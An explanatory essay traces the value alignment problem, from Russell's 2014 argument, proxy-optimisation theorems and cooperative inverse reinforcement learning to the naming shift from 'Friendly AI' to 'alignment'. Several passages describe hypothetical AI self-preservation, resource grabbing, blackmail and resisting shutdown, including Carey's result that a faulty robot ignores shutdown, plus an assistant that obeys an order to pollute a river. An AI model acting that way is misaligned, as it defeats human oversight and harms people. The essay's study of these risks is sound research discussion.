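# The value alignment problem: from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

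## What is the value alignment problem?

The value alignment problem is the problem of making a machine's objective agree with what people want. It arises because designers usually build an AI system around a preset goal, and goals are easy to state badly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularized the phrase from late 2014, when many people worried about the problem still spoke of "Friendly AI".

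Russell and Peter Norvig later defined the problem in the first chapter of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence* (fourth edition, 2020), as bringing "the objective we put into the machine" into agreement with what we truly prefer. This is easy for chess, because the objective comes with the game, but harder for driving. A designer might tell a self-driving car to reach its destination safely, but every road carries some risk, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress, and how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake its passenger.

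A researcher who gives a system the wrong objective in a simulator can reset it, correct the objective and try again. That remedy no longer works once the system is deployed, and Russell and Norvig expect the damage to grow with the machine's intelligence. Even winning at chess could be a harmful objective if it were the machine's only one and the machine could reason beyond the board. Such a machine might, without malfunctioning, blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power.

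### Utility functions and expected utility

AI researchers often write an objective as a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Because the outcome of an action is seldom certain, the machine chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

A hypothetical courier robot can choose between a fast route, with a 90% chance of arriving early (utility 10) and a 10% chance of getting stuck (utility 0), and a slow route that always gets it there on time (utility 8). The fast route has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot takes it. If the fast route runs through a school playground but the designer never assigned a utility to that, its expected utility is still 9 and the robot still takes it.

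In a 2015 answer for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. AI research, Russell wrote, had made great progress on the first, with ever stronger methods for searching, learning and predicting. But it had followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as given from outside, and so as somebody else's responsibility. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips would make decisions that Russell called "just plain dumb", even though it might invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips.

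### Russell's argument

Russell popularized the phrase with an argument of a few paragraphs in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment that Edge published beneath Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had called the fear of an AI takeover a re-creation of old religious ideas. He had also argued that any danger from killer drones would lie in the drones and hardly at all in the algorithm that steered them.

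Russell's reply starts from the ability to make high-quality decisions, not from consciousness or evil intent. Quality here means the expected utility of the actions taken, under a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. Russell then raises two difficulties. The first is that this function may not match the values of the human race, which are at best very hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire physical and computing resources. It needs no survival instinct for this, because almost any task is more likely to succeed if the machine is still working on it and has more resources.

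The two difficulties are much worse together than apart. A machine with a faulty objective and no tendency to protect itself is a nuisance that its owners can switch off, and a machine that protects itself while pursuing exactly the right objective might do no harm. But a machine that has a faulty objective and also protects itself has a reason to resist correction.

Russell argues that optimising even a slightly wrong objective can do great harm. Suppose that the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective includes only *k* of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

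In a simple hypothetical example, a machine divides 100 units of effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, so that *s* + *c* = 100. The human wants both, with a utility of √(*s* × *c*), which is zero if either is missing. But the designer has told the machine to score only speed.

| Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) | Machine's score | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
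| 80 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | about 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The machine picks *s* = 100 and *c* = 0, which is worth nothing to the human, while an even split would have been worth 50. If the machine starts at 20 units of speed, its first gains in score also benefit the human, and anyone watching at that stage would conclude that the objective was a good one. Past the halfway point, each further gain leaves the human worse off, and the last few units do the most harm. A weak optimiser that stalled at 80 would have done little harm.

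The argument applies only when the variables trade off against each other, as they do here, where every increase in speed reduces care. If the machine could raise speed without drawing on anything that care depends on, it would have no reason to change care, and leaving care out of the objective would do no harm. Russell is therefore right to say that the problem arises "often" rather than always.

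Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the claim holds. In their model the world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a resource constraint limits how high they can all go together. The robot is given a stand-in objective, or proxy, that includes only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, so it would not have finished optimising.

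Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, and their second theorem gives the conditions for one. Loosely, suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that the minimum of some attribute the proxy omits is low enough. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually drive the human's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The speed-and-care example meets the conditions of the first theorem but not the second, because care cannot drop below zero and so neither can the human's utility.

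They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. An even split gives each a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If the system optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to about 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

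It is less clear how much this proves about real systems. The meta-review for the NeurIPS conference (2020), where the paper appeared, welcomed it as a novel formal treatment of an important issue but raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The theorems concern a robot that optimises one fixed proxy without limit, and few systems run for that long without human intervention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a robot can do real good if it keeps the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, or if the human keeps revising the proxy. The second method works only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to revise the proxy.

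### Learning the objective

Russell goes further than revising the proxy. He argues that designers should build machines that learn what people want, instead of giving them a fixed objective. In his 2015 Edge answer, he proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, a rule that scores each step, and works out how to behave. In IRL, the system infers the reward function from the behaviour of someone who presumably acts on it. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances.

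Russell did not think this would be easy, since humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and their values vary from region to region. But he saw reasons for hope. Most of what people have written or filmed is evidence about human actions and what other people thought of them. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem before they sell robots for the home. And a risk-averse machine that began with very broad assumptions about human values ought to consult people at length before it did anything serious.

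*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes two flaws in using IRL alone. The first is that a robot that adopted the human's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself, which nobody intends. The paper instead gives the robot a single permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the human does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot watches, which is a poor way to teach. Teaching works better when the human explains the steps and shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot asks questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

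Hence cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which they offer as a formal definition of the value alignment problem itself. A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive identical payoffs. It consists of:

- a set *S* of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
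- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each parameter θ describes one way the human's preferences might be, and a reward function *R* that turns a state, a pair of actions and a θ into a number;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from *P*₀. The human sees θ, but the robot does not. At each step, both observe the state, act, receive the same reward, and see each other's action. The human teaches and the robot learns because doing so increases their shared reward, not because the rules require it.

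In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paper clips and staples. A paper clip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose that θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paper clips, and that the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely. If the human considered only their own two items, they would make two paper clips, worth 1.04. The robot, taking this at face value, would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 paper clips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, those items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that the human values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2, so the efficient demonstration that IRL assumes is not always the best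 one to give.

Researchers now mostly call these assistance games, and for years they could solve only tiny ones. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used goals such as collecting lemons and had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Work on the theory also continues; *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, studies a game in which the robot sees the human's move before choosing its own.

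Russell wants the approach, above all, to produce a machine that lets people stop it, and the machine's uncertainty about what they value is supposed to give it a reason to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is considering an action which it believes the human would value at +10 with probability 0.6 and at −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. If the robot asks first, and the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by deferring. If it were already certain that the human would approve, it would gain nothing by asking.

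That reasoning depends on the robot having a correct model of the human. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which a programming mistake sometimes flips a sign in the robot's version of the human's reward function, and showed that the faulty robot then has no reason to obey an instruction to shut down. The incentive to obey therefore disappears in the kind of failure a shutdown button is meant for.

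### What "value" means here

Aligning a machine with human values raises the question of whose values to use. Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, put the question in its usual form in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* (2024), asking what alignment with human values could mean when people have never agreed on one conception of the good life. He contrasted the individualism of Silicon Valley with the communal traditions of China, and also pointed to differences within the West.

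In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels printed Russell's reply that, to his knowledge, nobody working on alignment believed in a single universal set of values to put into a machine. Gardels also included a passage from *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, in which Russell treats the question he was answering as the most common misunderstanding of his proposal. Russell uses "value" as it is used in economics and AI, where it is roughly the same as utility and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". In everyday speech, values are what a person draws on to settle a moral dilemma. Russell wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not to destroy the human race by accident, and he thinks it better to speak of human preferences because "values" sounds like morality.

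On this account, the machine learns to predict which life each person would prefer, instead of being programmed with values, and it treats its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. It could in principle keep a separate model for every person alive. It also doesn't have to resolve moral dilemmas, because they have good arguments on both sides and a machine could get most of them wrong without catastrophe.

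On the clash between cultures, Russell answered that a simple utilitarian AI, which maximises the sum of everybody's utilities, already contains the plurality Gardels asked for. Actions that affect only Chinese people or only Americans will reflect the preferences of the people affected. When an action affects both groups and they disagree, somebody has to make a trade-off, even if the United Nations makes the decision.

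Russell's reply meets the objection as Gardels stated it, since a sum doesn't require people to agree about the good life. But a sum does require a common unit, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss, and the reply doesn't provide one. Russell's own example also fits poorly with a sum. He says that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life wins every time. Such a rule limits what may go into the total, and somebody has to choose it.

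A deeper criticism is that the field does replace values with preferences, and is wrong to do so. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call four assumptions "preferentist": that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that aligning a machine with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. They criticise all four. Their case against the first matters most for the meaning of "value", because it would apply even if there were only one human.

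They argue that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out why. Two travellers might both choose the train over the plane, one for the climate and the other from fear of flying. A machine given only their identical preferences could not tell which of them would welcome a plane that ran on clean fuel. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, so a system that learns only the rankings may go wrong as soon as a new option appears.

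Some values also cannot be compared on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, a small rise in income on one side would decide the choice, but here it would not. A utility function cannot represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

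Russell could reply that his machines are meant to be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but that uncertainty doesn't help if no utility function fits the person. The textbook itself acknowledges that people may not have consistent preferences. The critics seem to be right about this, at least for a machine meant to manage large parts of someone's life. They accept that a learned reward function can work for narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people weigh their values against each other easily enough. They would align each broader system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

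Practice has not followed them so far. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, finds that current methods rest on the implicit claim that aligning a model with preferences also aligns it with values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on value alignment, finds that most never define "values" and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

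## Who named the problem, and how did the name replace "Friendly AI"?

Russell probably suggested the word "alignment" to other researchers in 2014. The earliest known published use of "value alignment problem" in its present sense is also his. But nobody has established who coined the phrase, and according to one report, Russell denies that he did.

### What "Friendly AI" meant

The older name, "Friendly AI", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the year before. He defined Friendly AI as the study of how to produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

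The definition concerns what the machine does, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that it did not matter how designers brought this about. A machine with good goals would satisfy it, and so would one that did no harm because its designers had limited its abilities or sealed it off from the outside world.

Yudkowsky's own design relied mostly on goals. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and that it would refine its idea of friendliness as it gained experience. Yudkowsky then proposed that such a machine carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever their wishes would then agree. Burden and colleagues note that he meant this as a design philosophy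 and left open how much agreement it would require.

The name "Friendly AI" had reached mainstream computer science well before anyone replaced it. In the third edition of their textbook (2009), Russell and Norvig discussed friendly AI and the difficulty of designing it, citing a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk.

### Why people wanted a new name

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the fullest account of the reasons years later, after a short talk with Yudkowsky. According to Bensinger, Russell and MIRI were both looking in 2014 for a term to replace "the Friendly AI problem", because the field was "starting to become a Real Thing". Both also disliked "the control problem", the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from harming its builders.

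If so, the dislike cannot have been strong. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) still described the institute's research focus as what Bostrom called the superintelligence control problem, and Russell later put "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible*.

"Value alignment" may also have replaced "Friendly AI" because it sounded more academically respectable, more like engineering than science fiction. This is a guess. Bensinger's remark about the field becoming real gives it some support, but he doesn't say that anyone found the old name embarrassing.

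The subject had a poor reputation. Russell discussed it with the charity evaluator GiveWell in February 2014, and GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), record several reasons why AI researchers paid little attention to long-term risks. Some still didn't take the topic seriously because for years it had been associated with science fiction and a fringe of the field that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Others took any warning as an attack on their work. The notes suggest developing a technical framework, perhaps starting at a retreat for about a dozen researchers, which might eventually attract government science funding. They don't mention changing the subject's name.

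In a comment on Russell's 2014 Edge essay, one reader of the forum LessWrong argued that talk of alignment could get companies and universities to take MIRI seriously. The reader suggested that a firm whose trading software rewrote itself would want proof that the software's goal was still to make a profit. Such a firm might support an institute that studied how to preserve an AI's goals, but not one that worried about friendliness and the fate of humanity. Because the reader was an outsider, the comment is good evidence of how the new name sounded at the time, but not of why Russell or MIRI chose it. Russell's own textbook had also covered the subject despite the old name.

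### The 2002 paper

The phrase "value alignment" had appeared in AI research twelve years earlier. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent with different aims and has to find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's. They made the user the principal and the machine the agent.

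A machine can perceive and do only a few kinds of thing, so it may have no way to represent what the user cares about. For example, a passenger might want to arrive rested and unafraid, while the car's controller registers only speed, steering angle and the distance to other cars. The controller could not use an incentive stated in terms of the passenger's comfort.

Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions necessary for trust between such mismatched parties and proved that it is always possible to create them. The proof is constructive, meaning that it shows how to create the conditions. They also drew distinctions that let the user rank how well different agents can be expected to behave. Meeting the necessary conditions doesn't guarantee that the machine deserves trust.

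They presented the paper at a symposium of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. Other papers in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* covered safe control by reinforcement learning, a system that adapts to car drivers, and what monkeys can teach designers about learning safely. In 2004, a contributor to another AAAI symposium wrote of "aligning agent held objective functions with human utility", which is very close to Russell's later statement of the problem.

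David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, pointed out the 2002 paper and thought it plausible that Russell got the phrase from it, but equally possible that he didn't. The paper had only 18 citations when Dalrymple checked. No one has produced a citation, letter or recollection that connects it to Russell, and "alignment" is a common enough word that he could have chosen it independently. The principal–agent approach has since returned independently of the paper. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses it to argue that value alignment is a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve it.

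### Competing accounts of 2014

Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the name "the alignment problem" to MIRI in a 2014 conversation, before anyone had used it in public, and that MIRI liked it and both began using it. He advises readers to treat his wider history with caution. His colleague Nate Soares had skimmed it and found that it didn't quite match his own recollections, but did not say which parts were wrong.

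Dalrymple instead traces the term to print. He says Russell used "the value alignment problem" in his Edge essay of November 2014, Bensinger picked it up from there, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. The AI alignment entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out definitions for the field, credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem". But someone who hosted Russell at an event reports asking him directly and being told that he had not coined the name.

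Dates can help decide between Bensinger's and Dalrymple's accounts. If MIRI got the word from the essay, its documents should have changed after the essay appeared. Bensinger checked the drafts of MIRI's research agenda and found "Friendly AI" still in use on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" in its place by 20 November.

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) is harder to date. It comments on a piece by Lanier dated 14 November. An online bibliography lists Russell's essay under the same date, which would put it comfortably before the second of MIRI's drafts. But the comments came after Lanier's piece, which John Brockman, the editor of Edge, introduced by saying that he hoped to publish a discussion of it. Russell's was one of the last. It disputes a point made by one contributor, Rodney Brooks, borrows a phrase from another, Nathan Myhrvold, and is seventeenth of eighteen in Edge's list.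 A LessWrong reader thought it a shame that so good a reply had appeared much later than the others, when the early readers had gone.

Russell's essay went up between 18 and 26 November 2014. In the blog post *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), dated 18 November, MIRI replied to the physicist Lee Smolin, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Kevin Kelly, who had all commented on Lanier. MIRI later added an undated update at the foot of the post, noting that Russell "has now added a nice reply", so his essay appeared after the post. Bensinger copied the essay to LessWrong on 26 November, according to the forum's list of recent posts, which survives beneath Morendil's *December 2014 Bragging Thread* (2014).

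Russell's essay appeared between 18 and 26 November, and MIRI changed its drafts between 23 October and 20 November. MIRI could have taken the word from the published essay only if the essay appeared by 20 November and MIRI rewrote its agenda almost at once. MIRI much more likely changed the drafts first or already knew the word from somewhere else.

That favours Bensinger's account, though less than it might seem to. Bensinger also supplied the dates of the drafts, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Nor do the dates show that MIRI got the word from Russell. MIRI could have taken it from its own writing, since its drafts had already contained phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and its earlier papers had occasionally used the wording of AI aligned with human values, among many others.

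The best evidence for the conversation is that Russell and MIRI ended up with the same word. GiveWell's notes from February discuss this problem under the heading "Defining value" and don't contain the word "alignment". (GiveWell's staff wrote the notes, so Russell may have used words that they didn't record.) By late November both Russell and MIRI were using "aligned" for what they wanted, and either had at most a few weeks to learn it from the other. They were in touch and both wanted a new name, so they probably didn't choose the same one separately.

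Russell's denial is compatible with this, since he may have suggested a word he had heard elsewhere, or one he regarded as plain English rather than a coinage. We also have the denial only second-hand, in a single sentence. If it is accurate, the credit on Arbital is wrong as it stands, and the most anyone can say is that Russell proposed the name and popularized it.

Dalrymple's account is more accurate as a history of how the public learned the phrase. Bensinger's repost on LessWrong had "AI value alignment problem" in its title. Not everyone saw the name as the important part. Two weeks later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Russell advised, reported on the essay in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). The report repeated his call for machines "provably aligned with human values" but left the name out.

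### How the new name spread

The old name remained in use for a time. Four days before Bensinger's repost, another LessWrong member had posted about an episode of the television series *Elementary* that dealt with "Friendly AI", and MIRI had called the subject "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" in its own blog post of 18 November.

MIRI made its change public in December 2014 with a research agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In the introduction, they wrote that researchers must find out how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version is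 bound to contain mistakes.

Only one of these is about choosing the right values. The later edition, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has one short chapter on "Value Specification". Its longest chapter covers reliable agent design, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on AI research. Its signatories included Yudkowsky, Soares, and three of the best-known researchers in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The letter, which CSER reprinted as *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, calls for systems that are "robust and beneficial" and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This describes the value alignment problem under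 another name. CSER's summary refers to research on robust AI "aligned with human interests", the phrase in MIRI's title.

A list of research topics accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who drafted the first version, observed that AI had so far concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". Russell was making the same complaint on Edge at about the same time. The three published the list later that year in the AAAI's magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). "Beneficial" was the word used in the documents that the most people signed and read, and it might well have become the name of the field.

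Russell kept using "value alignment". Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported that Russell named containment and value alignment as key research problems in a public lecture in Cambridge. Listing them separately made value alignment narrower than Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky's definition would have covered both. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, gives $342,727 as the amount recommended for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", which pursued his idea of learning preferences from observation. MIRI came to treat Russell's Edge essay as a standard reference. In MIRI's 2016 agenda on machine learning, Taylor (2016) introduced the key technical obstacles by quoting the two difficulties Russell had named in the essay.

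In 2017, after a conference at Asilomar in California, the Future of Life Institute published a set of principles for AI, one of which was titled "Value Alignment". Under this principle, designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour "align with human values throughout their operation". The principle covers behaviour as well as goals, so it is broader than the problem of stating an objective correctly. In an article on the principle, the institute credited Russell with having "helped pioneer the idea", which is a weaker claim than Arbital's and easier to defend.

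Russell presented the phrase to a general audience in a TED talk the same year. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire, and said King Midas could have given the same warning. "In modern terms, we call this 'the value alignment problem'", he told the audience, but he did not say who had named it.

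## Why was "value" dropped, and what does "alignment" mean now?

MIRI dropped "value" because its researchers thought that giving a machine the right values was only part of the problem, and they wanted a name for the whole problem. Russell kept using "value alignment" for the part that concerns a machine's goals. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, adopted "alignment" and gave it a narrower meaning. As a result, people who agree about what a machine did can still disagree about whether it is aligned.

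### Arbital's definitions

In his Arbital page *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) defined the subject as how to build sufficiently advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He kept "value alignment problem" as Russell's name for the main subproblem, making the AI's preferences match human ones. These could be the preferences people have now or idealised ones, such as those they would have if they knew more.

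Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* fits these problems inside one another. In this table, each problem is part of the one above it.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Value achievement | How can intelligent life from Earth achieve an acceptable share of its potential value? |
| AI alignment | How can people create AIs that produce good outcomes when they run? |
| Value alignment | How can people create AIs that want to bring about good outcomes? |
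| Value identification | How can people pick out good outcomes in terms an AI can use to make decisions? |

Value achievement is the widest problem because AI may not be the only way to solve it; people could try to make humans smarter, for instance. But an alternative has to be safer than building an aligned AI and also improve humanity's overall position. A sealed-off machine that only proved theorems might be quite safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

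Value identification is the narrowest term. Designers who solved that problem would still have to make the machine pursue the outcomes they had identified. AI alignment also covers precautions in case the designers fail, such as building a machine that doesn't resist correction or confining it to limit the harm it can do.

"Value" in these names is a placeholder for whatever the speaker thinks AI should ultimately bring about, such as human flourishing or coherent extrapolated volition. People who disagree about that goal would still face many of the same technical problems, such as keeping an AI's preferences stable while it rewrites its own code, and the placeholder lets them work on those problems together. It doesn't suit someone who believes that every sufficiently intelligent agent will come to pursue the right goals, because on that view there is no value alignment problem to solve.

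Yudkowsky and Russell also meant different things by "value". Russell treats value and utility as roughly the same, but Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* uses "value" for what an AI's programmers *should* want from it and "utility" for what an agent actually optimises. By this convention, a machine that maximises paper clips gets more utility from every extra clip, but the clips may have no value.

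Yudkowsky explained "alignment" by comparing AI to a rocket, which has to be pointed in a particular direction once it is built. He disliked "control problem" because it sounds as if the rocket is already pointing the wrong way and people have to wrestle with it. He also objected to "AI safety" because it suggests that one group builds the machine and another then makes it safe. Engineers don't have a separate theory of "bridge safety" for keeping bridges from falling down, and he thought that good outcomes should likewise be part of building an AI.

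The rocket analogy fits value alignment better than it fits the whole field, because pointing something in a direction sounds like giving it a goal. Yudkowsky defined alignment in terms of outcomes, and he counted even debates over how quickly an AI might gain new abilities as part of alignment theory. Christiano later raised the possibility that the field had taken a suggestive name and then defined it as "whatever is important".

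### Why MIRI wanted the shorter name

According to Bensinger, MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it didn't want people to equate the problem of learning values with the whole alignment problem. MIRI's research supports this explanation. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced its second research agenda, describes eight areas of work, several of which are about limiting the damage when a machine's objective is wrong. One is to measure how much a system changes the world and discourage large changes. Another is to design systems that stop when they have done a job well enough.

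The announcement also describes a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. One line of research would make the robot notice that it doesn't know whether cats are food and ask somebody. Another would make it assume that anything doubtful isn't food, because ruling out too much does less harm than ruling out too little. Either approach would keep the robot from cooking the cat, even though it hasn't learned how much its owners value the cat.

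Bensinger's second objection to "value alignment", which he gives as his own opinion, is that the phrase can suggest that humans and machines each have values and somebody has to bring the two sets together. Russell didn't mean that either, since the robot in CIRL begins with no reward of its own to reconcile with the human's. Bensinger adds that people usually think of values as human, while "goals" and "preferences" apply equally well to machines, and that Yudkowsky had long used "values" to mean humanity's true preferences.

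The change was gradual and incomplete. Early versions of Yudkowsky's page called the whole field "value alignment theory" and gave "AI alignment theory" as an alternative. Arbital's *AI alignment* pages still include a glossary of "Value Alignment Theory". MIRI may always have had reasons for the change, but Yudkowsky took some time to act on them.

### How the meanings parted

Bensinger traces the split between Russell and MIRI to the old name, "Friendly AI". He says it gradually became clear that they had understood the term differently, and that each had carried that understanding over to "alignment". Russell wanted machines with good goals that would defer to humans, while MIRI wanted good outcomes by whatever technical means would produce them, including limits on what a machine could do. Keeping a dangerous AI from escaping a secure computer would be a partial success for MIRI, but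 it would not make the AI's goals any better aligned in Russell's sense.

MIRI's own usage also changed. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of December 2014 referred to systems "aligned with human interests". A footnote suggested that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording, because MIRI didn't want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines. Eighteen months later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) asked how to keep a system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". The operators are a much smaller group, though the paper also said that capable systems should not pose risks "to society at large".

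Bensinger says that by "aligned" MIRI came to mean something like "aimable". The rise of deep learning had persuaded it that AI was advancing too fast for anybody to work out humanity's extrapolated volition in time, so the first powerful AI would have to do something more limited. MIRI's favourite test case was to have an AI produce two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without doing anything strange or disruptive along the way. This requires very precise control over what the AI does but almost no moral philosophy.

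Christiano called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when Bensinger suggested "alignment" in an email discussion. Christiano thinks he misunderstood what Bensinger meant by it. In April 2018 he published his own definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant believes its owner likes apples and goes to buy some, but the owner prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it is trying to do what the owner wants. Learning more about the owner would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

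In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano called this property "intent alignment". The label is easy to misread because it refers to the AI's intentions, not the human's. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is instead about how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", a standard that the assistant that comes home with apples fails to meet.

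These differences matter most when the operator wants something bad. Suppose a factory owner tells an AI assistant to save money by emptying a tank of solvent into the river at night. The owner knows this will harm the town downstream and wants it done anyway. The assistant understands all this and does as it is told.

| What "aligned" requires | Is the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|
| The AI tries to do what its operator wants (Christiano) | Yes |
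| The AI behaves as its user intends (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*) | Yes |
| The AI's behaviour serves its operators' interests (Taylor and colleagues) | Probably, unless the owner is caught; but it fails their further condition about risks to society |
| The AI pursues human preferences (Russell) | Yes if the owner's are the only ones that count; probably not if the town's count too |
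| Running the AI produces good outcomes (Yudkowsky) | No |

Russell's answer depends on how many people the machine serves. The CIRL game has one human, and a robot that learned the owner's preferences perfectly would empty the tank. But Russell's reply to Gardels described a machine that adds up everybody's preferences, and the harm to a whole town would probably outweigh one owner's savings. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit make the same distinction between direct and social goals for AI systems in general.

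Christiano's definition describes a relation between a machine and its operator. Calling a machine aligned doesn't imply approval of it, and a bad operator can have an aligned machine. Bensinger sees some merit in this usage because it makes plain that people could use a well-aligned AI to do harm. He also reports Yudkowsky's worry that it would lead idealistic young researchers to think alignment means making AI useful to powerful people, and that they would avoid the field.

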